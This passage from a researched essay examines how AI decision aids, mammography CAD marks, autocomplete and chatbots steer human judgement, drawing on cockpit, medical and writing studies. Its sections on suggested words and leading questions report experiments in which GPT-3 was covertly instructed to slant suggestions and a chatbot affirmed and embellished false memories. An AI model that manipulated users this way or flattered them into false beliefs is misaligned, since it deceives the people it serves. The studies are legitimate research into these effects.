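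The more useful comparison for a designer is between exploring the evidence and getting a recommendation. Their estimates differ by 0.10. If the groups were about equal in size, the p-value would be roughly 0.1, so the difference could be due to chance. The cockpit experiment had the same weakness.

There is better evidence that the threshold changed differently across the groups. Between training and testing, it fell significantly in the groups that had a plain or explained recommendation, but not in the group that explored the evidence without a recommendation or in the group without AI. People may need less evidence as they get used to recommendations. All the groups became better at telling real themes from false ones, and the group that explored the evidence improved most.

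They also worked slowest, taking an average of 48.5 seconds per puzzle, against 28.9 seconds for people with a plain recommendation. Taking two-thirds longer would be a major drawback for someone with hundreds of files to check, since the threshold is more stable but accuracy is the same. A pilot making one diversion decision might accept the delay if there is enough fuel.

It is uncertain whether the lower threshold did any harm. At the baseline of 1.16, people were very cautious and said yes only when they had strong evidence. A plain recommendation would lower the threshold to 0.97, which is closer to neutral but still cautious. If sensitivity were 1 (an assumed figure), the hit rate would rise from about 25% to 32%, and the false alarm rate from about 5% to 7%. With equal numbers of real and false themes, accuracy would rise from about 60% to 62%. Benk and Miller worry that people who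 oversee an AI cannot catch its errors unless their threshold is independent of it. That is a good reason to measure the change, but it does not mean that every change makes decisions worse.

Benk and Miller also write that experts are as susceptible as novices. Their participants were all lay people, and the "experts" were those who knew more about the task. This group had higher sensitivity, but their thresholds were not noticeably different. To show that knowledge gives no protection, the researchers would need to find that recommendations changed the threshold equally in people with more and less knowledge. They plan to test real professionals, but the current result provides little evidence about people such as airline captains.

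### Measuring whether people changed their minds

Signal detection theory can compare groups, but it does not show whether an AI changed a particular decision. To find that out, researchers can ask people to decide once before seeing the AI's output and once after. Campagner and colleagues used this method in four studies of medical diagnosis. They report 330 clinicians, but the four samples they describe add up to 314.

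The first decision, the AI's answer and the final decision can each be right or wrong, so there are eight possible patterns. Two of them matter most when the AI is wrong: a doctor with the right answer can switch to the AI's or keep their own. Campagner and colleagues compare the two in a measure of *automation bias*, the tendency to be misled by a machine:

automation bias = odds of switching to a wrong answer / odds of keeping a right one

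Suppose a doctor makes 100 decisions, switches from right to wrong four times, and resists wrong advice 12 times. The odds are 4/96 and 12/88, and dividing the first by the second gives about 0.31. A value above 1 would mean the AI misled the doctor more often than the doctor resisted its wrong advice.

A matching measure, *self-anchoring bias*, treats the doctor's own first answer as the anchor. It covers cases where that answer is wrong and the AI is right. A value above 1 means the doctor kept the wrong answer more often than they accepted the correction.

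The *influence index* measures how much closer the doctor's decisions moved to the AI's, whether or not the AI was right. It is the agreement between the doctor's final decisions and the AI's, minus the agreement between the doctor's first decisions and the AI's, both corrected for chance. If a doctor agrees with the AI in 70% of cases at first and 80% afterwards, and chance alone would produce 50%, the corrected figures are 0.4 and 0.6, so the index is 0.2.

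| Study | Clinicians | Final agreement with AI | Automation bias | Self-anchoring bias | Influence index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopy videos | 274 | 81% | 0.21 | 1.90 | 0.13 |
| X-rays of the spine | 7 | 72% | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 21 | 79% | 0.30 | 0.96 | 0.18 |
| Knee scans (MRI) | 12 | 71% | 0.02 | 6.94 | 0.00 |

Agreement with an AI can be a misleading measure of how much people rely on it. The radiologists who judged the knee scans ended up agreeing with the AI in 71% of cases, almost as often as the orthopaedic doctors who judged the X-rays. But most of the radiologists had reached the same answer before they saw the AI's, and they changed only 6% of their decisions, while the orthopaedic doctors changed 24%.

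The automation bias figures are all well below 1, so in every study clinicians resisted wrong advice more often than they gave in to it. The figure for heart traces, 0.30, which Campagner and colleagues call "particularly high", is high only compared with the other three. Self-anchoring was the larger problem in two of the studies, which supports Collins's view that people often follow good advice too little.

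The method may have contributed to this result. Someone who has just written down a diagnosis may be reluctant to change it, and might follow the AI more if its answer came first. The figures therefore don't measure how much the same AI would influence doctors in a clinic where they see its output straight away. The samples were also small, especially the group of seven doctors who judged 12 X-rays each.

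Averages also hid large differences between users. Among the medical professionals who read heart traces, novices who saw the AI's diagnosis without an explanation changed about one decision in four, always to match the AI. Experts changed fewer than one in ten. The radiologists who read knee scans saw a coloured map of the important areas with the AI's diagnosis in half of the cases, and they agreed with the AI less often in those cases. Lai and Tan found the opposite with highlighted words, so marks beside a recommendation do not always make people follow it more.

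The endoscopy study came closest to testing hints, because the AI marked suspected lesions in the videos with arrows and circles. Clinicians changed about 8% of their decisions after seeing its output, more often for the better than for the worse. But for two-thirds of the videos, they had to say whether a certain kind of lesion was present, and a circle around a suspected lesion practically answers that question. The same circle would be a hint if the clinician had to choose a treatment.

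## How marks, silence and questions can steer without recommending

A system that only gives hints leaves the choice to the user, but its designer still decides what to mark, what to leave unmarked and how to word a question, and each of these decisions can sway the user's judgement. A bright mark can lead the user to give one fact too much weight, and a missing mark can make something look safe. Suggested wording can supply ideas that writers then treat as their own, and a question can contain an assumption that the user accepts without noticing.

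Researchers have tested all four effects, though often in tasks that only partly resemble using a decision aid. The closest match is breast screening, where software has marked X-rays for more than 25 years.

### Marks that attract attention

*Computer-aided detection* (CAD) is software that marks suspicious areas on medical images. In breast screening, doctors and trained radiographers, known as readers, examine mammograms (X-rays of the breast) and recall a woman for further tests if they suspect cancer. *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* describes the marks as a way to draw the reader's attention to an area so that the reader can decide whether it looks abnormal. The marks are therefore local hints. *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings* reports that CAD use with digital screening mammograms in the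 United States rose from 5% in 2003 to 83% in 2012.

A mark shows the reader where the software found something suspicious, but it also stands out from everything around it. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, point out that marks laid over a mammogram capture attention and cover tissue that readers may need for their overall impression of the image. In earlier experiments, both missed cancers and false alarms increased when the software was wrong, so Patterson and Kunar tested a message beside the image instead.

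*Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* shows how marks affect readers' decisions. Nineteen radiologists judged 120 cases with and without CAD. In 31 of the cases, the woman had been told her mammogram was clear but developed cancer before her next screening. The software marked the site of the cancer in 16 of these. It also put at least one mark on 73 of the 89 healthy cases, so a mark did not amount to a recommendation to recall the woman.

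| | Without marks | With marks |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 32.2% | 42.1% |
| Healthy cases recalled | 16.9% | 23.9% |
| Sensitivity, d' | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Evidence threshold, c | 0.71 | 0.45 |

The last two rows are approximate because they are calculated from the pooled readings of all 19 radiologists. They suggest that the marks hardly improved the radiologists' ability to tell cancer from healthy tissue. The radiologists found more cancers mainly because they recalled women on weaker evidence, and every one of them recalled more women with CAD than without it.

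Fewer than 1% of women screened have cancer, so a lower threshold means recalling many healthy women for each extra cancer found. If these rates applied to 1,000 women, eight of them with cancer, the marks would lead readers to find about 0.8 more cancers and recall 69 more healthy women. Real figures would differ, because this test used cancers that earlier readers had passed over. A screening programme might still accept this trade-off, but nobody had decided to make it here.

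The experiment does not show how much of the change came from the marks' prominence. To find out, researchers would have to give another group the same information in plain text. The pilots who found Berlin's red mark hard to ignore provide more direct evidence of prominence, but only through their remarks.

A mark can draw readers' attention to the right place without convincing them that anything is there. In *Observer training for computer-aided detection of pulmonary nodules in chest radiography*, six readers looked for small growths in the lungs and dismissed 32 of the 192 correct marks. Of those 32 marks, 25 were on growths that were hard to see.

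### Reading a missing mark as an all-clear

When software marks suspicious areas of an image, the unmarked areas seem to have been checked and cleared. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, studied what happens when the software misses a cancer. They selected 60 cases, including 30 cancers, 20 of which the software had missed. It had left some of those 20 mammograms unmarked, and on others it had marked only areas away from the cancer.

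The 20 readers had all taken part in an earlier British trial, in which the software missed about a third of the cancers. Alberdi and colleagues made the new cases resemble the old ones so that readers would not notice how much worse the software had become. On average, the readers recalled a surprisingly low 52% of the women with cancer. To check whether the cancers were simply hard to see, the researchers showed the same cases to 19 other readers without CAD. These readers found significantly more of the cancers, and the difference was largest for cancers the software had failed to mark correctly.

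The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random because they planned the second study only after seeing the results of the first. Twelve of the 20 readers with CAD were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 without it. If radiologists are the better readers, this difference should have helped the group with CAD, so it does not explain the result. Readers had instructions to look at the films in the normal way before looking at the marks, but this evidently did not protect them.

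Of the experiments on these effects, this one most closely resembles hints in a decision aid, because the readers did a version of their normal job and the marks named no diagnosis. However, the researchers filled the test with cases on which the software had failed, so the experiment shows how such failures affect readers, not how often they would do so in a clinic.

A reader can reasonably take some comfort from a missing mark. Suppose a tool leaves 10% of cancers and 30% of healthy mammograms unmarked (invented figures). The odds of cancer in an unmarked mammogram are then a third of what they were before the tool examined it. If the tool instead leaves 30% of both unmarked, a missing mark doesn't change the odds. The readers in this experiment had seen the software do better in the trial, and the researchers had hidden the change from them. Collins's objection to experiments that mislead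 people about an AI's accuracy therefore applies here too.

That defence does not cover facts the software never checks. The software did not check traffic at Hanover, so the missing mark there contained no information, but on the screen it looked the same as a missing mark for a value the software had checked and found acceptable.

#### Who gains and who loses

*How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) reanalyzed data from the British trial, in which 50 readers judged 180 cases, including 60 cancers, once with CAD and once without. The trial's own researchers had found no significant effect of CAD on the average reader.

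Povyakalo and colleagues suspected that the average was hiding opposite effects. They measured the difficulty of each cancer by the share of readers who missed it without CAD. They measured each reader's ability by subtracting the share of healthy cases the reader recalled from the share of cancers the reader recalled, again without CAD. They then estimated how the software changed the chance of finding a cancer:

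- The 44 less able readers found 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8).
- The six ablest readers found 14.5 percentage points fewer of the 15 harder cancers (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 25.7).

The software had marked most of the easier cancers correctly and most of the harder ones incorrectly, so its marks were missing where readers most needed help. The ablest readers had the most to lose, because they could find many of the harder cancers on their own. With the software, the less able readers made about 32 more correct decisions out of 1,980, and the ablest made about 13 fewer out of 90.

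This analysis was exploratory, and the researchers chose the cutoffs between groups after looking at the data. The six best readers may also have been partly lucky in the unaided readings used to select them, in which case they would have done worse the second time with or without CAD. Povyakalo and colleagues thought this unlikely to matter much, because readers' ability was not significantly related to the share of cancers they found unaided. But the p-value for that relation was 0.08, so this is only weakly reassuring. A new experiment should test the result with readers and cases sorted in advance.

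*Improved Cancer Detection Using Artificial Intelligence* summarises a 2015 study of 271 radiologists and more than 300,000 patients in ordinary clinics, which found no benefit from CAD and a significant fall in sensitivity. The study was retrospective, so clinics with and without CAD may have differed in other ways, and the software was older. Newer software misses fewer cancers, which makes a missing mark more trustworthy. However, readers may then search unmarked tissue less carefully and be less likely to find the cancers the software still misses.

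### Suggested words

Autocomplete software suggests the next words as someone writes, and the writer can accept or ignore them. It recommends what to type but not what to believe. To someone forming an opinion, though, a suggested sentence works a little like a hint, because it presents one argument and leaves out others.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues tested whether an AI's writing suggestions can change the writer's opinions. An AIhub announcement called it the first study to show that writing with an AI tool can sway a person's opinion. The researchers asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. One group wrote unaided. The other two received suggestions from the language model GPT-3, which had hidden instructions to argue that social media is good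 for one group and that it is bad for the other. A suggestion appeared about one and a half seconds after the writer paused.

People who had not taken part then rated each sentence. Compared with unaided writers, those with the favourable model were about twice as likely to argue that social media is good, and those with the critical model were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. The average difference in written opinion was about half a standard deviation.

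Some of this was convenience, since accepting a sentence is quicker than writing one. The effect was largest among people who finished in under 160 seconds, but it was still about half as large among those who took four to six minutes. Writers also composed 63% of their sentences entirely themselves.

More importantly, in a survey after the writing task, 45% of the people who had written with the favourable model said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written unaided. On the full answer scale, the favourable model moved opinions by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical model by 0.19. These effects are small, but they came from about six minutes' work on a single post.

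Few writers noticed the slant. When the model supported their view, 10% said its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% when it opposed their view.

#### Why writers adopt the ideas

*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, examines what happens while people write with autocomplete. The researchers interviewed 19 writers while replaying a recording of each person's session, and analysed logs of 1,291 others. People normally start writing by searching their memory for something to say. With autocomplete, a suggestion often appeared before they had finished searching, so they began judging the suggestion and then built on it. A topic was much more likely to appear in the finished text if the model had suggested it, even after the researchers accounted for words the writer had copied directly.

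The writers felt fully in control because they could always edit the text. This is close to backward reasoning. An acceptable suggestion can displace a better idea that the writer would have had a minute later.

#### Did warnings help?

*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two later experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, with 2,582 people in total. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education. One group had no help, and another received suggestions that favoured the tests. A third group read the AI's arguments as a list before writing, to test whether the arguments alone were enough to change people's views.

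On a five-point scale, people who wrote with autocomplete ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than people who wrote unaided. The list had a weaker effect. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% of autocomplete users who accepted none of the suggested words. These people may have differed from the rest, since they chose to refuse the suggestions. But people who refuse arguments in favour of tests are probably more likely to oppose tests, which should have hidden the shift instead of creating it.

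The second experiment, with 1,097 people, measured opinions weeks beforehand and used four political topics, including the death penalty and fracking. Opinions again moved towards the AI's side, while the control group's did not. This time the researchers warned some people about the bias before they wrote and told others straight afterwards, but neither measure reduced the shift.

Williams-Ceci said the team was surprised that the advance warning failed, since similar warnings have worked against misinformation. A general warning does not identify which of a writer's ideas came from the AI, and writers who learn of the bias afterwards may already feel that those ideas are their own. The experiments did not test this explanation. They also measured opinions only over the short term, so the effect may fade over time or grow with repeated use.

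*Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes a senior neuroscientist who is not worried about using AI feedback on her grant proposals because her "mind is active". The writers who felt in control would probably have said the same. The mammography results also give reason to doubt that expertise protects people, since the most skilled readers seemed to lose the most.

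These experiments are less like decision support than the mammography studies are. The researchers made the models argue strongly for one side, and raters judged that 86% of the complete sentences suggested in the 2023 study supported that side. A cockpit table is much less one-sided. The experiments are closer to a system that comments on the user's plan in full sentences, where the designer or the model has to choose which strengths and weaknesses to mention first.

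### Questions that assume an answer

A question can pass on a false belief without stating it. In an experiment by Loftus and Palmer, people who watched a film of a car accident estimated the cars' speed differently depending on whether the question used the word "hit" or "contacted".

In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery and assigned them at random to four groups. One group had no interview. A second answered 25 yes-or-no questions in a written survey, and a third answered the same questions from a scripted chatbot. In the fourth, a chatbot based on a language model asked the questions and also commented on the answers.

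Five of the 25 questions were misleading. One was about a security camera outside the shop where the robbers had supposedly left their car, but the robbers had come on foot. Anyone who thought only about the camera accepted that there was a car. If a person in the fourth group confirmed the false detail, the chatbot told them they were right, added more invented details and praised their attention.

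All four groups then answered questions about what they remembered. The table shows the percentage of the five false details that people remembered.

| Group | Straight afterwards | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No interview | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that commented | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The survey doubled the number of false memories, a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations based on the published averages. The scripted chatbot did not differ significantly from the survey, so there is no clear sign that a question is more misleading when a machine asks it. The chatbot that commented produced significantly more false memories than either, but besides asking questions, it gave people false information and told them they were correct.

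The survey and the scripted chatbot are therefore the relevant groups for hints. Even these groups lack an ideal comparison, because the people without an interview answered no questions at that stage. A group that received 25 neutral questions would have shown how much of the effect came from the false assumptions.

Decades of research support the basic effect of misleading questions, but the evidence for the extra effect of the chatbot's comments comes mainly from this experiment, and nobody seems to have published a direct replication. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) reports that false beliefs can grow as a person and a chatbot influence each other. Its transcripts came from 19 people who had suffered fairly severe delusional episodes and had sent their chats to a study of chatbot harms, so it cannot show how often this happens or whether questions cause it.

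Witnesses in a memory test also could not replay the video, while a pilot who is asked about a wet runway can check the runway data. But a question can also assume a goal, and checking the data won't correct that assumption. On Flight 3378, a system might have asked, "Would a more direct route save enough fuel?" This question names no airport and contains no false fact, but it assumes that the crew should continue to their current destination. Asking "Which airports can you reach with the fuel you have?" would have made them consider the destination itself.

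### Mistakes people make without hints

Unaided judgement is not a neutral standard. The people who had no interview remembered about twice as many false details after a week as they had at first, though no one had misled them. In the 2023 writing experiment, people who wrote unaided argued against social media more often than for it, yet as a group they were evenly divided when asked directly. Even without AI, some pilots overlook the traffic at Hanover.

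Readers of mammograms also miss many cancers when they work unaided. *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts* reports that between 16% and 27% of cancers that appear between screenings were already visible on the earlier films. *Retrospective Review of Missed Cancer Detection and Its Mammography Findings* puts the figure at about a third for newly diagnosed breast cancers in general, though a cancer is easier to see once you know where it is. Some readers never look at the right spot, and a mark can help them directly. Others see the abnormality but dismiss it as harmless, so a mark helps only if it changes their mind.

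*Validation of deep learning-based computer-aided detection software use* tested software that marks possible abnormalities on chest X-rays. Readers accepted its mark for 78 of the 117 abnormalities they had missed without it, or 67%. Experts and non-experts accepted the marks about equally often. They accepted 74% of the marks on distinct abnormalities and 55% of those on obscure ones, so the marks helped less with abnormalities that were harder to see. The software missed 13 abnormalities, but 12 of these were found by at least one reader. Readers and software together can therefore do better than either alone, as long as readers keep searching where there are no marks.

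This is a good argument for comparing hints with what people do unaided instead of with perfect judgement. But a hint still helps overall only if the oversights it corrects outnumber or outweigh the new mistakes it causes. That balance can also differ between users, as it seems to have done between the most skilled mammogram readers and the rest.

A system also pushes everyone who uses it the same way, so their errors are more likely to coincide than errors people make on their own. In Europe, two readers often examine each mammogram, which finds 5 to 15% more cancers than a single reading. This works because one reader sees some of what the other misses. If both rely on the same software, a missing mark could make both overlook the same cancer.

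### Harmful steering and useful changes of mind

A large effect on the user may be good or bad. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), researchers asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then assigned them at random to a chatbot that argued either for it or against it. The conversation had the same form in both cases. Moving someone away from a false theory is a useful change of mind, and moving someone towards it is harm, so the size of the change does not tell the two apart. (The researchers had the chatbot correct its false claims afterwards.)

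When the correct answers are known, researchers can check whether a hint made people better at telling cases apart or only changed how much evidence they needed before saying yes. In the experiment with 19 radiologists, the marks mostly steered readers toward saying yes on less evidence, though a programme that was missing too many cancers might want that effect.

Political opinions can't be checked against correct answers, but the list of arguments in the first experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues provides a baseline for comparison. Someone who reads a good argument and changes their mind has learned something. Autocomplete changed people's opinions more than the same arguments did as a list, and the extra change is harder to defend as learning. People may have read the list less carefully, though, in which case some of the difference would come from autocomplete users paying more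 attention to the arguments.

Making users suspicious of the system would not separate the two either. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, 2,144 Americans discussed an economic policy question with ChatGPT, which was told to persuade them of economists' consensus view while remaining truthful. Some first read a warning that the model's training data favoured the opposing political party. People who thought the model was biased were harder to persuade. This warning was more pointed than the one about autocomplete, and people knew they were talking to a chatbot that disagreed with them, which may be why it worked. But it made people less receptive to a correction that most economists would have considered right.

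The user's own reasons are often the best guide to whether a hint biased a particular decision. A doctor who looks again because of a mark and finds a growth in the lung can point to the growth, and the mark no longer matters. A pilot who avoids Berlin because its braking action is marked red, while believing that the braking action is fine, has no such reason.

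## Whether to add recommendations in an emergency

An emergency strengthens both the case for a recommendation and the case against it. A pilot with only a few minutes to choose an airport has less time to reason from the facts, which makes a recommendation more useful, but also less time to notice that the recommended airport is a bad choice.

Pilots in the cockpit experiment gave reasons for and against adding recommendations in an emergency. One told Zhang and colleagues that a crew can spend hours on FOR-DEC, but a crew with fuel for only half an hour has to decide on gut feeling, often badly. Four pilots thought AI could reduce human error, for example because it does not overlook things under time pressure. Two others warned that pilots would have to double-check a recommendation, which could slow them down. One said that a pilot who wants to question the computer and also use everything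 it offers would "probably need ages to figure it all out".

### Status displays and command displays

Aviation researchers studied this choice long before the current AI systems. They distinguish a *status display*, which shows the condition of the aircraft or its surroundings, from a *command display*, which shows the action to take. "Ice on the wing" is a status, and "lower the nose" is a command. Airliners have long had both kinds, such as the altimeter, which shows a status, and the flight director, a pair of bars that guide the pilot's steering, which shows a command. A command is a recommendation, while a status is plain data, or a hint if the display singles out a problem.

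Icing is a good test because pilots cannot easily see how badly ice is affecting the aircraft. Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002) explain in *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* that pilots mostly judge ice by its thickness on the wing, but its shape matters too. Before an icing accident near Roselawn, Indiana, in 1994, the aircraft's flight recorder was storing 96 kinds of data that the crew could not access in real time. Bragg and colleagues therefore proposed a system that measures how ice changes the aircraft's performance and control, and informs the pilot. Such a system could make mistakes, because in their simulations the sinking air in a long atmospheric wave sometimes reduced performance in much the same way as ice.

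*Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001) compared two displays for a smart icing system. Twenty-seven pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches with icing. Nine had no decision aid, nine had a status display and nine had a command display. The researchers varied whether the aid was accurate, whether the type of icing was familiar, when the icing began and whether the autopilot was on.

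| Information from the aid | Status display | Command display |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Better than no aid | Better than no aid |
| Inaccurate | Worse than no aid | Worse than no aid, with a particularly high cost |

Inaccurate information also did more harm when the type of icing was unfamiliar. Few pilots have much experience of any particular emergency, so those who most need help may be the least able to tell when it is wrong.

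The status display could also cause harm, because a wrong status can easily lead to a wrong action even when the display names no action. A pilot should lower the nose if ice makes the wing stall, but usually has to raise it if ice makes the tailplane stall. A pilot who believes a wrong report about where the ice is may therefore move the nose the wrong way.

Sarter and Schroeder conclude that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless designers can assume that the aid is perfectly reliable. That condition seems too strict, because an aid that gives a wrong command once in 10,000 emergencies could still do far more good than harm. Their results better support the weaker conclusion that the case for a status display gets stronger as errors become more frequent or more harmful. The study had nine pilots in each group, so it gives only a rough idea of how much worse a wrong command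 is than a wrong status.

A status display also has to be quick to read. Coury and Boulette (1992) trained 20 people to identify the state of a system from either digits or a polygon, then cut the time available to as little as a quarter of what each person had taken in training. How people coped depended on the display format and on how uncertain the system's state was. In an emergency, a poorly designed status display could therefore be worse than a good command display, even if the status it shows is correct.

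### Why pilots obey collision-avoidance commands

Airline pilots already accept commands from a computer in one kind of emergency. A collision-avoidance system tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders, radio devices that reply to its signals. If another aircraft comes too close, the system first gives a *traffic advisory*, typically 20 to 48 seconds before the two would be closest. This is a hint because it points out the other aircraft without naming a manoeuvre. The pilots look for the aircraft and get ready to act. If the danger continues, the system gives a *resolution advisory*, such as a command to climb or descend, typically 15 to 35 seconds before that moment.

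An accident in 2002 shows why pilots should follow the commands of their collision-avoidance system. Two aircraft were approaching each other at the same altitude near Überlingen in southern Germany. An air traffic controller told the crew of a Tupolev passenger jet to descend, and moments later their system commanded a climb, but the crew continued to descend. The crew of the other aircraft, a Boeing cargo jet, were also descending, following a command from their own system. The aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board. International rules now direct pilots to follow the system's command even when it contradicts a controller's instruction.

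The Tupolev crew had a plausible reason to follow the controller, but they could not know what the other aircraft would do. The two collision-avoidance systems had coordinated their commands so that one aircraft would climb and the other descend, a protection that can fail when only one crew obeys. But a pilot who rejects the recommended airport in a diversion does not usually endanger another aircraft.

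| Condition | Collision avoidance | Diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Time available | Seconds | Minutes or longer |
| Possible actions | A few vertical manoeuvres | Many airports, each with several advantages and drawbacks |
| Facts that matter | Mostly the positions and movements of the two aircraft, which the system tracks | Many facts, some of which the system lacks |
| Correcting a mistake | The system updates about once a second and can reverse its command | Changing airports becomes harder as fuel runs low |
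| Usual cost of an unnecessary action | A temporary change of altitude | Disrupted passengers, higher costs and perhaps a worse place to land |

Commands work well here because all these conditions hold and pilots practise responding to commands. Having little time would not be enough on its own, because if the system often lacked the decisive fact, as the diversion system did at Hanover, pilots who obeyed quickly would only carry out the mistake sooner. Collision avoidance has gaps too, since the system cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder. But pilots know about this gap, and it is much narrower than the range of facts a diversion system might lack.

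### A rule for when to recommend

The trade-off can be written as a simple rule. This is an illustration, and nobody should use it to certify a cockpit system. A system should add a recommendation to its hints when:

value of time saved > chance that the recommendation is wrong × added chance of following it × loss

The "added chance of following it" is how much more often users choose the wrong option when the system recommends it than when they have only hints. The difference was 25 percentage points on the Hamburg flight, but this could easily be due to chance.

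Suppose the system recommends a bad airport in 4% of emergencies, and landing there scores 1,000 points lower than landing at a good one. The expected loss is 0.04 × 0.25 × 1,000, or 10 points. Suppose also that a recommendation saves 60 seconds. If a passenger is having a heart attack, each second might be worth 0.5 points, so the time saved is worth 30 points and the system should recommend an airport. If the destination has closed but the plane has plenty of fuel, each second might be worth 0.01 points, so the time saved is worth only 0.6 points and the system should give only hints.

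These calculations assume that the pilot accepts the recommendation without checking it. If checking prevented half of the added errors, the expected loss would fall to 5 points.

| Situation | Time saved | Value of time saved | Expected loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack, no check | 60 seconds | 30 | 10 | Recommend |
| Heart attack, 45-second check | 15 seconds | 7.5 | 5 | Recommend |
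| Heart attack, 60-second check | None | 0 | 5 | Hints only |
| Closed destination, no check | 60 seconds | 0.6 | 10 | Hints only |

If the check uses up all the time that a recommendation saves, there is no longer a reason to recommend, even though the check catches half of the added errors. In this example, the check has to take less than 50 seconds. Something similar may have happened in the cockpit experiment, where recommendations alone were no faster than hints. Zhang and colleagues think pilots spent as much time reviewing the recommendations as they saved by seeing good options straight away.

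The rule leaves out an important benefit of a correct recommendation, which is that it can also improve the pilot's choice. Suppose that 10% of pilots with hints would choose an airport that is 100 points worse than the best one, and that a correct recommendation would prevent this. If the system is right 96% of the time, the benefit is 0.96 × 0.10 × 100, or 9.6 points. With the 0.6 points for time saved, the total for the closed destination is 10.2, slightly more than the expected loss of 10. A recommendation can therefore be worthwhile even when nobody is in a hurry.

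The chance of a wrong recommendation is also hard to know at the time of the decision. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, point out that users often know only how reliable a system is overall, so they cannot decide case by case whether to follow it. An emergency can also make the system less reliable. On Flight 3378, the lowered landing gear caused the emergency and made the fuel forecast wrong. A system that relied on that forecast could have wrongly recommended Vienna even if it had been right on nearly every other flight.

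### When a few more seconds are worth it

Time pressure could also make people more likely to follow a wrong recommendation. In the experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, people followed false AI predictions 19 percentage points more often when they had 10 seconds than when they had 25. That evidence was weak, and the participants were not experts making dangerous decisions.

If the same difference did apply to pilots, the rule could show when waiting is worthwhile. With the invented figures above, waiting an extra 15 seconds would gain 0.04 × 0.19 × 1,000, or 7.6 points. After a heart attack, the delay would lose 7.5 points, so the gain and the loss are almost equal. If the destination is closed, the delay would lose only 0.15 points, so the pilot should wait.

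A waiting period is less useful when the mistake comes from missing data. The participants had the students' records in front of them, so they could use the extra seconds to look again and notice a reason to disagree. But another 15 seconds with the diversion table would not have revealed the traffic at Hanover.

The cockpit experiment cannot show whether urgency makes bad advice more dangerous, because the bad recommendation came on the flight with the least time pressure. Most pilots in the recommendations group still followed it, so people can follow bad advice even when they have time to question it.

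### Hints beforehand, a recommendation afterwards

A system can also give hints during normal flight and add recommendations only once something goes wrong, so that pilots get more help when they have more to do. In their earlier interview study, Zhang and colleagues mention *clumsy automation*, which makes work easier when there is little to do but harder when there is already too much. A large table of hints could have this effect if pilots had to read it for the first time in an emergency. In the combined design, they read it beforehand, and the recommendation then helps them choose.

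The design seems to work when the preparation fits the emergency, as it did after the heart attack. The recommendation mostly confirmed a choice the pilots already had in mind, so it was most useful to those who had little need of it. But it was still a second opinion, and it could have challenged a bad plan.

The result was less reassuring for the engine failure, where three of the eight pilots in the combination group considered only the system's first recommendation, while all eight with recommendations alone considered several. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the first airport recommended may have matched what the three pilots had already learned from the hints. But they may also have stopped looking because the system had named an airport. None of the combination group used a prepared plan on this flight, so the more favourable explanation is uncertain.

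On the Hamburg flight, Zhang and colleagues could not tell from the pilots' spoken thoughts whether recommendations affected the combination group differently, but the published counts suggest they did. At least six of the eight pilots in that group considered the recommended airports, and at least three of these pilots also thought of the traffic. In the recommendations group, five pilots considered those airports, and none of them thought of the traffic. Seeing hints first may have helped pilots look beyond the recommendations, but with so few pilots, the difference could be due to chance.

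#### What an interruption does

A pilot's preparation can go out of date during an interruption. An aircraft flying at 300 knots covers 25 nautical miles in the five minutes it might take to secure a failed engine, so an airport that was ahead may now be behind. A runway that was long enough before the failure may also now be too short. If the system names an airport as soon as the pilot returns to the table, the pilot may start from that airport instead of working out what has changed.

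The system could show what has changed before it recommends anything, for example by marking the airports that have become unsuitable and those that are now much closer. This would take a few seconds, but it might let pilots update their earlier plan instead of replacing it with the system's recommendation. The hint version already does part of this by putting a border around new marks, and similar marking could cover everything that has changed since the pilot last looked.

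This would not solve the problem on the Hamburg flight, where most pilots had prepared for the wrong type of diversion. They would have had to prepare for several types, which takes more effort and may not be realistic on every flight.

Some benefits of earlier hints could remain after an interruption. Nine pilots said using the system in normal flight would make them more familiar with it and improve their situation awareness. A pilot who has used the table for an hour knows where to find the flight times and what they include, even if the times have changed. This could help the pilot check a recommendation faster.

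Zhang and colleagues conclude that the combined design needs further measures to keep pilots reasoning forward after an interruption. For example, the system could show its recommendation only after the pilot has decided. Some pilots proposed that the system instead mark each airport as suitable or unsuitable, without choosing among the suitable ones. This would shorten the search, but a strict limit for suitability could rule out a good option. On the Hamburg flight, it might have excluded Berlin because the runway there was slightly wet.

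### Two regulators' positions

#### Medical software in the United States

In the United States, the urgency of a decision affects whether medical software needs regulatory oversight. In 2016, Congress excluded decision support software that meets four criteria from the legal definition of a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets these criteria in non-binding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which it published on 6 January and reissued on 29 January. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Cooley, describes the changes from the 2022 version as incremental.

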